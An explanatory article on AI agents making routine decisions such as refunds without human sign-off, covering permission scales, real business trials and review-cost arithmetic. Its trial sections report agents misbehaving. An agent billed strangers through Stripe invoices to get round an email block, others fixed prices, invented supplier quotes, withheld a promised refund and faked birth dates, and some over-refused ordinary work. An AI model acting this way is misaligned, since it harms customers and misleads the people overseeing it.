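# Autonomous agents making routine organisational decisions without human sign-off

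## What it means for software to decide without sign-off

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an organisation's staff would otherwise make one at a time, such as whether a customer gets a refund, a claimant keeps a benefit or a payment goes out. In some organisations, the software only recommends, and an employee gives sign-off, which is approval of a particular decision before it takes effect. In others, decisions take effect without sign-off.

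The practice of letting software decide without sign-off is much older than current AI. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), already described automation spreading from repetitive clerical work to decisions about tangible, measurable things. The software that makes decisions now also includes blockchain programs and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself.

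In an invented example, a retailer's refund desk receives 10,000 requests a month. An AI agent reads each request, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and pays or refuses. It gets 2% of the requests wrong, or 200 a month, either paying refunds the policy forbids or refusing ones it allows. Human review costs $3 per request.

### Routine decisions

A routine decision is a frequent decision of a known type that an organisation makes under an existing rule or policy. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who in 1960 separated "programmed" from "nonprogrammed" decisions. Gorry and Morton (1971) quote his definitions in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to think it out each time. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured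 and consequential".

Simon regarded programmed and nonprogrammed decisions as ends of a continuum, and a single queue of work can hold cases from both ends. Deciding whether to accept the return of an unopened kettle is almost entirely programmed. A customer's report that the kettle set fire to her kitchen may arrive through the same web form, but the refund policy gives little guidance on how to handle it.

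Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", which describe the problem rather than the computer. They also divided a decision into Simon's three phases: noticing that something needs deciding, working out the possible courses of action, and choosing one. A problem is fully structured only if a procedure covers all three. Their example is stock control in a firm that knows its demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately. When stock falls below a set point, a formula gives the quantity to reorder, and the order follows automatically.

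Refund requests are less tidy. The policy lists the outcomes and the conditions for each, but customers describe the facts in their own words, sometimes with a photograph. Older software agents could do little with such material. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* that those systems depended on handcrafted rules and structured data, whereas agents that use a language model can interpret ordinary language and adapt their steps as they go. As a result, software can now routinely handle many decisions that were already routine for clerks.

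The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions* suggests a rough test for programmed decisions. One person can teach such a decision to another fairly easily, because the teacher can explain the criteria and how they affect the outcome. If the retailer's experienced clerks cannot explain to a new colleague why they grant one request and refuse another, the decision is not routine in Simon's sense, however many such requests come in.

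Simon's wording counts "consequential" among the marks of a nonprogrammed decision, which is a drawback because stopping a benefit can be routine for the agency and ruinous for the household. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by treating routineness and the severity of consequences as separate attributes, alongside the clarity of the goal and the number of possible solutions. It contrasts two manufacturing decisions. Inspecting the paint on car parts is routine and has two possible outcomes, and mistakes are tolerable. Choosing the site of a new factory also has a clear goal, but the decision is rare, there are a great many options, and a mistake is very hard to undo.

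### Deciding and enforcing

Marx and colleagues break an action into a trigger, a decision and its execution, with an optional control after the decision or the execution. In the paint example, a part arrives (trigger), the system judges whether the paint has visible defects (decision), and the part goes to the rejects or on to the next stage (execution).

Enforcement here means carrying out the consequence of a decision, such as stopping a payment or closing an account. An organisation can automate the decision or its enforcement alone. The refund agent could decide while a clerk releases the money, or a manager could decide while software blocks the account. The distinction matters because most of the harm starts with enforcement. A wrong refusal that is still waiting in a queue has only delayed the customer, and somebody can still change it.

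### Four kinds of decider

The simplest decision-making software follows a fixed rule, a condition and a consequence that somebody wrote down in advance, as in Gorry and Morton's example of stock reordering. If the rule contains an error, the software repeats it exactly. Suppose a retailer's policy counts the return period from delivery, but a programmer counted it from the order date. Every customer whose parcel is slow enough wrongly loses part of the return period, and the program keeps refusing valid requests until someone corrects that line. Because the error is always the same, an investigator who confirms one mistake can use it to find all the others.

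A model that has learned from past cases gives each new case a statistical score, such as an estimated chance of fraud, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Paint inspection can work this way. Marx and colleagues describe a company that had thousands of annotated past examples, from which a model learns to accept or reject parts. A stricter threshold lets fewer bad parts through but rejects more good ones, and no threshold prevents both errors unless the scores separate good parts from bad perfectly. The model also depends on new cases resembling old ones, so Marx and colleagues would have a person check the system's results when the factory introduces an unfamiliar part.

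Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and they run as written once their conditions hold. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page on the Ethereum blockchain's website, uses Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, where the right input guarantees a particular output. For example, a crop insurance contract can pay the farmer automatically after a drought. The contract has no access to anything outside the blockchain, so it needs an oracle, a service that supplies data such as rainfall or prices. A smart contract can fail in the same ways as any fixed rule, and it can also run correctly on bad data, a danger that Ethereum's page on *Oracles* describes. Interactions with the contract are irreversible, so a wrong payout can be recovered only if the recipient returns it or the code provides a remedy.

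An AI agent has more freedom than any of these. At the refund desk it might read the complaint, check the courier's records and ask for a photograph before deciding, then take a different route with the next customer. Its characteristic fault is that it may treat similar cases differently. Two people with the same broken kettle could get different answers because one wrote a more persuasive message, or because the model's output varies from run to run. Ethereum's computers, by contrast, always produce the same result from the same starting state and input. Marx and colleagues also warn that AI can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. The retailer could measure its agent's inconsistency by submitting the same request several times and varying only the wording.

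If a fixed rule made the 200 monthly errors, they would probably share a cause, and a single correction would remove them. An agent's errors could be scattered across products, customers and causes, leaving no single line to correct.

### Organisations that run on smart contracts

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and treasury in smart contracts, and its members usually govern it by voting with tokens. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014), a guide by a co-founder of Ethereum, presents the DAO as an outgrowth of an earlier idea, the decentralised autonomous corporation.

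The word "autonomous" can mislead, because people still make the decisions in the design that Ethereum's page *What is a DAO?* describes. They vote, and the code then authorises the payment automatically. This removes the official who could have refused to carry out the vote. Some DAOs still have such officials, because 5 to 20 trusted members control the wallet that holds the money and carry out what the vote decided. Voting also does not guarantee that the membership as a whole is in charge. Buterin himself now considers token voting inefficient and open to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

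A timelock is an enforced delay between approving an action and carrying it out, which restores some time for second thoughts. In the version that OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* documents, a proposer schedules an operation, and an executor can trigger it only after a minimum delay. During the delay, accounts with the right to cancel can stop the operation, and users who dislike it can withdraw their money. Anyone who wants to shorten the delay has to schedule that change too and wait out the current delay.

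### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each case, watch with the power to intervene, review decisions afterwards, or only set the policy. At the refund desk, approving each case means 10,000 reviews a month, which cost $30,000 at $3 each.

Watching takes less staff time, since one supervisor can follow many cases, but it works only if there is time between decision and enforcement. If the agent pays within a second of deciding, the supervisor can in practice only review the payment afterwards, even if their formal role is to intervene beforehand. A delay of a few hours before payment would give them time to intervene, as a timelock does in a DAO.

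A person who reviews decisions afterwards cannot prevent the first wrong refund, but can correct a wrong refusal and spot a pattern of errors early. In the last position, the person writes the policy and sees no individual cases.

Organisations can combine these positions, usually through escalation, in which the agent passes a case to a person with the power to decide it. The retailer might let the agent settle ordinary returns, have it escalate the kitchen fire case to a manager, and have someone read a sample of the returns it settles each week.

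*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a different scale, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this scale, a person who approves actions before they happen counts as an "operator", and the "approver" is involved only in high-consequence situations.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

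Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil technology company, distinguish what an AI agent can do from what the organisation allows it to do, much as a new employee may be able to sign a contract but have no right to. They rate each system on both, from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for permission. The capability scale starts with models that recognise patterns when someone calls them and ends with systems that could run entire operations. The table gives the permission scale, with the refund desk added as an illustration.

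| Permitted level | What the agent may do | What people do | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Perform one bounded task when a person calls it | Carry out the work | A clerk has the agent fetch the order history |
| A2, "instructions on" | Advise | Decide and act | The agent recommends a refund; a clerk decides and pays |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out several steps, subject to approval, reversal or another safeguard | Supervise | A clerk approves each payment, or the agent issues store credit that a clerk can cancel |
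| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, even through irreversible actions | Set goals and limits; handle exceptions | The agent pays refunds up to a limit and escalates the rest |
| A5, "mind off" | Decide and act under an authorised policy | Set the policy | The agent settles every request, with no routine human involvement |

A3 requires either approval or the ability to reverse an action, so some actions within A3 need no individual sign-off. Whether a refund counts as reversible is debatable. The retailer can cancel store credit, but money that has reached a customer's bank account is much harder to recover.

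To assign a level, the organisation first rates the system's capability, which limits how high the level can be. A C3 system, for example, can receive A3 at most. The organisation then considers the possible damage, whether people can undo it, and who would be accountable for it, and chooses a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

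ExxonMobil runs two systems with less authority than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue that goal through several steps on its own (C4), but a person approves its consequential actions (A3) because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but it only advises (A2) because wrongly sized equipment cannot be replaced once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation to future work, so the two cases illustrate the method without testing it.

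The ceiling fits AI agents better than it fits older software. Taken literally, it would limit a simple program to A1, where the program runs only when a person calls it, but stock systems have placed orders unprompted for decades. Zheng and colleagues also allow that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a tightly limited task, which is hard to reconcile with their ceiling. Marx and colleagues are more convincing. They separate the complexity of a task from the autonomy of whatever performs it, and observe that very simple tasks can be fully automatic.

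Delegated authority is the set of decisions an organisation allows an agent to make, which may differ from the set it is able to make. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish this authority from autonomy, by which they mean how independently the agent makes its decisions in practice. The refund agent might have authority over every request under $50 and still consult a clerk on half of them.

### Approving a rule is also a decision

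Even at A5, people define and authorise the policy before the agent starts work, so software that decides without sign-off is acting on an earlier human decision. That decision covers thousands of cases that the person who approved it will never see. Zheng and colleagues place accountability with the organisation that delegated the authority. The person who approved the policy may also be the accountable owner, the named individual who answers for what the agent decides, but the organisation has to appoint the owner explicitly.

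How much such an approval is worth depends on the kind of software making the decisions. A manager who approves a fixed rule can read it and work out what it will do in any case she can think of. With a statistical score, she can check the error rates on past cases and choose the threshold. With a smart contract, she can read the code but has to trust the oracle that supplies its outside data. With an AI agent, she approves a policy in ordinary language without knowing exactly how the agent will apply it. She can find out only by trying the agent on test cases and then checking what it does with real ones.

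## How well AI agents decide on their own today

Researchers have tested AI agents on work ranging from running a whole company to making the same decision 25 times. Agents do worst at running whole companies. In 2026, two companies, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, let agents run a shop, a café and more than 20 online businesses with real money, and none of these businesses made a profit. Agents do better on narrower work, although few published figures measure their errors.

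### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, hands real businesses to AI agents to study what happens. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), released on 5 December 2026, three of the newest models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) sets out the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

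All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Andon ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. All 15 businesses lost money, so one that did nothing would have beaten them all, and Astra came closest to doing nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, while some of its rivals' businesses lost several hundred dollars. According to Andon, Astra calculated that inaction would be the most profitable strategy. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Andon attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

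The short run made that pessimistic conclusion more likely. Every sale came through Google Ads, which cost money immediately, while repeat customers and recommendations take weeks to arrive. The season also mattered because several of the businesses sold Christmas goods or services. A person with the same $1,000 and 77 hours might well have lost money.

Five businesses per model are also too few for a reliable ranking. One of Fable's, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for half of that model's losses, and without it the average loss would be about $128. The evidence that Fable sells poorly is somewhat stronger. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its eleven sales imply roughly 650 clicks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, which is still below 4%. The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which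 Andon did not publish.

The ban on unsolicited messages probably prevented worse problems. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial without such a ban, in which seven agents each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, it switched to sending invoices because the payment company Stripe would email them. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in invoices the same way, and Bottleneck's staff voided all the invoices from both agents.

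In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours instead of starting from nothing. Users rose from 61 to 66, the app earned no new revenue, and the trial lost $447.

### A simulated year

A simulation can cover a much longer period, and researchers can repeat it from the same starting point. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

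In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, about four times the leader's balance. Andon calculated this from assumptions about products and haggling, so a person playing the simulation might earn a different amount.

A newer model can be worse at running a business than the one it replaces. In *Vending-Bench*, Andon co-founder Petersson (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He links the drop to Anthropic removing a part of the training that taught business skills. An organisation that upgrades the model behind a working agent therefore has to test the agent again, even if the new model scores higher on most other measures.

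The final balance also does not show how the agent made the money. Petersson describes agents that fixed prices with competitors and invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that it would refund $3.50, did not send the money, and then considered whether to send it at all. A refund agent would have the same incentive to withhold money if the retailer judged it by how little it paid out.

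It is uncertain whether agents would treat real customers this way. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was only part of a simulation. Petersson cites this as a reason to test agents in real businesses.

### Vending machines, a café and a shop

Andon's real trials began with Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic in which an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Claudius lost money in the first phase. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase it had a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links. The business expanded to San Francisco, New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. By the end of 2025 the best models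 could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon's own account.

The agents remained easy to fool. After the second phase, Anthropic still found them worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded its agent to give away the entire stock.

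In spring 2026 Andon ran a harder test, a café in Stockholm with human baristas and an agent named Mona as manager. Mona set the business up competently. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how it worked through the lease, listed the urgent tasks, advertised jobs and hired two baristas. Mona sold one customer 300 coffee vouchers for $952, and the café took more than $4,000 in its first 14 days. Fortune (2026) reports that the café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

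Running the café from day to day went worse. Under its first model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000, which Petersson counts as a $6,000 loss before fixed costs. When a reporter visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen in the café showed that only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor remained. Fixed costs probably explain most of the difference between that drop and the $6,000 loss.

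Andon replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the results improved modestly. Petersson acknowledges that the comparison is poor, because Gemini managed the café while the opening publicity was drawing unusual crowds. By November the café was still not making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's token costs, the charges for the text that the model reads and writes, equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

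Andon gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a San Francisco shop on a three-year lease and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the staff. By Petersson's figures, the shop made 512 sales from 4 March to 22 June 2026, took in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on tokens. That is about $31 of computing for an average sale of $34, before Andon pays for goods, wages or rent. The retailer's refund desk should need far less computing per case, but its managers would have to measure that cost before counting the $3 they save on a human review as a gain.

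### How the agents go wrong

Apart from outright misconduct, such as Qwen's invoices, most errors in these trials involve memory, gullibility, over-caution, invented facts or a lack of initiative.

Poor memory caused much of the damage at the café. Mona, the AI agent in charge, ordered 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon and is quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent loses track of an old order when it drops out of that text. Any one napkin order may look sensible, and the mistake becomes visible only next to the previous orders.

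Other bad orders happened because an agent that works through email and chat messages knows only what somebody has told it about the building. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key.

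Luna's most publicised decision, the dismissal of a shop worker in August 2026, also involved a memory failure. Luna had forgotten an attendance policy it wrote months earlier. When the worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action on the contract. Andon's staff eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

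Headlines about an AI firing a human overstate what Luna did, because Andon is the worker's legal employer and Luna only advised, which is level A2 on Zheng and colleagues' permission scale. The case also provides little evidence that agents are harsh managers, since Petersson thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

An agent is gullible when it treats a claim in a message as a fact. A customer emailed Mona that he had a 99% discount and asked how to use it. Mona, still running on Gemini, replied that the barista could enter it at the till. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people tried to trick the agent several times on most days at every one of the company's deployments in AI laboratories and technology companies, where they enjoy doing so. Customers of an ordinary retailer may try less often, but they have more to gain. If a customer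 writes that an employee has already approved a refund, the agent needs to look for that approval in the retailer's records.

A more suspicious model has the opposite fault of refusing too much. GPT-5.5 was much harder to trick at the café, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been worth taking, though nobody knows whether it would have made money. The clearer cases come from MMM-Bench, where Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and filed 21 requests for human help. It also turned away a Santa actor who could have done the job within the 24-hour limit. At a refund desk, over-caution would mean refusing valid requests or passing too many to a person. Wrong refusals are easy to overlook because they save the retailer money and some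 customers give up without complaining.

Agents also make up missing information. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms in MMM-Bench, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person, so a manager who counted only finished tasks would have rated it highly.

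An agent can draw an unfounded conclusion from true facts. When Andon's staff asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it examined the sales records and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. A refund agent could make the same mistake with its own past decisions. If it has always refused claims made after 30 days, its records will show no paid late claims, and it might conclude that late claims are never valid.

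Lack of initiative is most obvious in Bottleneck's trial, where almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. The Next Web also observes that all of Luna's major decisions so far followed a human prompt. This fault matters less for routine decisions such as refunds, because each incoming request prompts the agent to decide. It would still matter if 30 customers asked for refunds because the same model of kettle overheated, since an agent could settle every refund correctly without warning anyone that the kettle was dangerous.

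### Narrower tasks

Agents have improved fastest on projects with a clear brief. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. Even at that rate, a client who accepted every delivery without checking it would receive work below professional standard more often than not.

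The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two of the six models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The score measures how much of Epoch's marking scheme the work satisfied, not the share of tasks fit to use. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a later round with newer models, in which none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

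Most of these tasks are longer and more open than a refund decision, but two older tests come closer to one. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested agents on handling simulated retail customers' requests to return, exchange or cancel orders under a written policy. GPT-4o, then a leading model, handled about 61% of the retail tasks correctly on a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of them. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025), from Salesforce, tested agents on simulated sales and service work. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the first message contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to obtain information over several messages.

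Today's models are much stronger, so neither test gives a current error rate. But the drops within each test still suggest that a retailer that tries each sample request once, with all the details filled in, will probably overestimate how well its agent copes with real customers.

Companies tend to publish the number or share of live customer service cases that an agent closed without a person, which doesn't measure how many it decided correctly. At the invented refund desk, that share would be 100% even though 200 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong, because a case counts as closed even if the customer was wrongly refused. To estimate the error rate, somebody has to check a sample of decisions against the policy.

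A Gemini agent running one of Andon's radio stations played a listener's request for a marching song associated with the Nazi-era German army. To measure how often agents would do this in a realistic setting, Andon's staff copied the station's accumulated history into a simulation and replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Gemini sometimes acknowledged the song's history in its written reasoning and still played it, so sensible reasoning does not guarantee a sensible action.

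A model that fails up to about 11% of the time could still refuse 25 requests out of 25 by luck. The retailer would need roughly 150 test requests without an error to be 95% confident that its agent is wrong on fewer than 2% of requests.

### From one good decision to a good run

An agent that decides well at each step can still do badly over a whole task. Suppose each step depends on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing a ten-step task without an error is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For a 34-step task, it is about 50%.

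Errors can compound in this way across the steps within a refund request, such as identifying the order, finding the delivery date, picking the right clause of the policy and working out the amount. They do not compound across the 10,000 requests, because a mistake on one customer's request does not normally affect the next. The desk's 2% error rate applies to whole requests, so about 200 go wrong each month. If each of ten dependent steps had a 2% error rate, about 1,830 requests would go wrong. To keep the total at 200, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

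Real agents do better than this arithmetic implies when they can notice and fix their mistakes. No agent could finish a year of Vending-Bench 2 at a profit if a single slip among thousands of messages ruined the run. A bad price loses a few sales until the agent changes it. If the agent at the refund desk caught and corrected half of its errors at each step, ten steps would succeed about 90% of the time. Steps the agent cannot undo, such as sending money to a bank account, deserve the most care.

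When an agent's errors are not independent, a long run can go worse than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. For example, an agent that has forgotten one delivery of napkins will probably forget the next.

### Teams of agents

Teams of agents can act less safely than one agent alone, so adding agents to check each other's work may not help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) examined why this happens. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and they more often ignored or deflected problems.

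Adding a second check can let more errors through if it makes each checker less careful. Suppose one careful agent at the refund desk would spot 80% of wrong payments and miss 20%. Two equally careful agents, making independent errors, would together miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and spots only 50%, they would together miss 25%, more than one careful agent working alone.

Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. A retailer that divides its refund work among several agents could likewise make one responsible for confirming that the policy allows a payment before it goes out.

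## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Whether an agent should decide without sign-off depends on the consequences of its errors as well as how often it makes them. A 2% error rate may be tolerable when the agent issues store credit but not when it stops people's benefits. An organisation therefore has to consider each decision separately. It lists the decisions, describes and scores each one, and assigns it to the agent, the agent with human review, or a person.

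### From a list to an assignment

Each entry on the list should be a single decision. "Handle refunds" is too broad, because it covers both the return of an unopened kettle and a claim involving a kitchen fire. A retailer might list accepting a return, refusing a late claim, and marking a customer as a suspected fraudster as separate decisions. For each one, it would record the rule that applies, how often the decision comes up, whom it affects and its consequences.

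*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends keeping a registry of what the team has delegated, with how much autonomy, why, and how well it has gone. Without a registry, delegation can grow by accident. For example, a retailer might give its refund agent access to the voucher system to look up old vouchers, then find months later that the agent has been issuing new ones.

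The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a company that followed this kind of procedure. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

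The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so it cannot show that Dayos sorted each request into the right category. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful because a person still knows what they read after an administrator withdraws their access.

Adding the scores together would be a mistake, because a clear rule and a high volume could then outweigh a catastrophic worst case. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate limits on critical errors that a good average cannot offset. By the same logic, a decision that could cause an unacceptable loss should not go to the agent alone, however well it scores otherwise. Legal restrictions on automated decisions also override the scores.

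### Six criteria

The first criterion is reversibility. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can rebook it, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws the same contrast between drafting an email and sending it, which suggests letting the agent write the draft and having a person send it. Some decisions are reversible only for a limited time, as when a retailer can cancel store credit only until the customer spends it.

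The worst loss is the largest loss that a single error could plausibly cause. Lonkar describes software that misreads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. If the software only summarises invoices, the error may waste a manager's morning. If it pays them, the company overpays by $11,250. A payment cap would reduce that loss without making the software more accurate.

Some results are much easier to check than others. A warehouse scan shows whether a parcel came back, but nobody can easily confirm that a kettle made a strange noise in a customer's kitchen. It can take a bank years to discover that it approved a bad loan, and it rarely learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

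Some rules are so clear that an organisation does not need an agent to apply them. Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, quotes Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers. He gives the example of a ban on approving customers whose business is in a particular country, which a fixed program can apply. A goodwill refund for a loyal customer is at the other extreme. If experienced clerks disagree about who deserves one, the retailer has no standard for judging whether the agent is wrong.

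Frequent decisions are easier to hand over because they provide more evidence of how well the agent performs. The desk handles thousands of ordinary returns a month, so it can soon estimate how often the agent errs on them. A wholesaler might return a whole shipment of kettles only twice a year, so the retailer would need 25 years to collect 50 such cases. But when a decision is frequent, the agent can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices it.

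The last criterion is whether the affected person can contest the decision. A customer whose request is refused can reply with evidence such as a photograph, but a customer whom the agent quietly marks as a fraud risk doesn't know there is anything to contest. People who receive refunds they were not entitled to have no reason to complain, so complaints mostly reveal wrongful refusals. The person must also be able to wait for an appeal, since winning one months later is too late for someone who needed the money for rent.

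The retailer's assignments might look like this:

| Decision | Worst plausible loss | Can staff undo it? | Can the retailer check it? | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit for a returned, unopened kettle | The price of the kettle | Yes, until the customer spends it | Yes, from the warehouse scan | Agent |
| Refusal of a late claim | The customer's money and future custom | Yes, if the customer objects | Yes, from the delivery date | Agent |
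| $2,000 bank refund for a faulty cooker | $2,000 | Rarely | Partly, from photographs | Agent with review |
| Marking a customer as a suspected fraudster | Loss of service for an honest customer | Only if somebody notices | Rarely | Person |
| Response to a report of a fire | Another fire | No | Only after an investigation | Person |

### When review pays for itself

For decisions that could go either way, a short calculation shows whether human review is worth its cost. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *L* the average loss per error, *c* the cost of a review, and *q* the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer stops. Without review, the expected loss per request is *e* × *L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *e* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Review is cheaper when

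*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

At the refund desk, *e* is 2% and *c* is $3. Suppose *q* is 50%. The retailer could measure *q* by planting known errors among the cases, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Review then saves money only if the average error costs more than $3 / (0.02 × 0.5), or $300. Over a month, the retailer would spend $30,000 to stop 100 of the 200 errors, or $300 each. If a typical error costs $40, the retailer should skip the review.

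Manufacturers have long used a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes quality expert W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", under which, given certain assumptions, a factory minimises its costs by inspecting either every part or none. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the same comparison, known as the cost-loss model, to work from the 1970s.

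The all-or-none answer holds only if every case carries the same risk. Suppose the refund agent can pick out 1,000 doubtful requests that contain 120 of the month's 200 errors. Their error rate is 12%, so reviewing them saves money if an error costs more than $50. The other 9,000 have an error rate of about 0.9%, so reviewing those saves money only if an error costs more than $675. Reviewing just the doubtful requests costs $3,000 and stops 60 errors, while reviewing all 10,000 costs $30,000 and stops 100.

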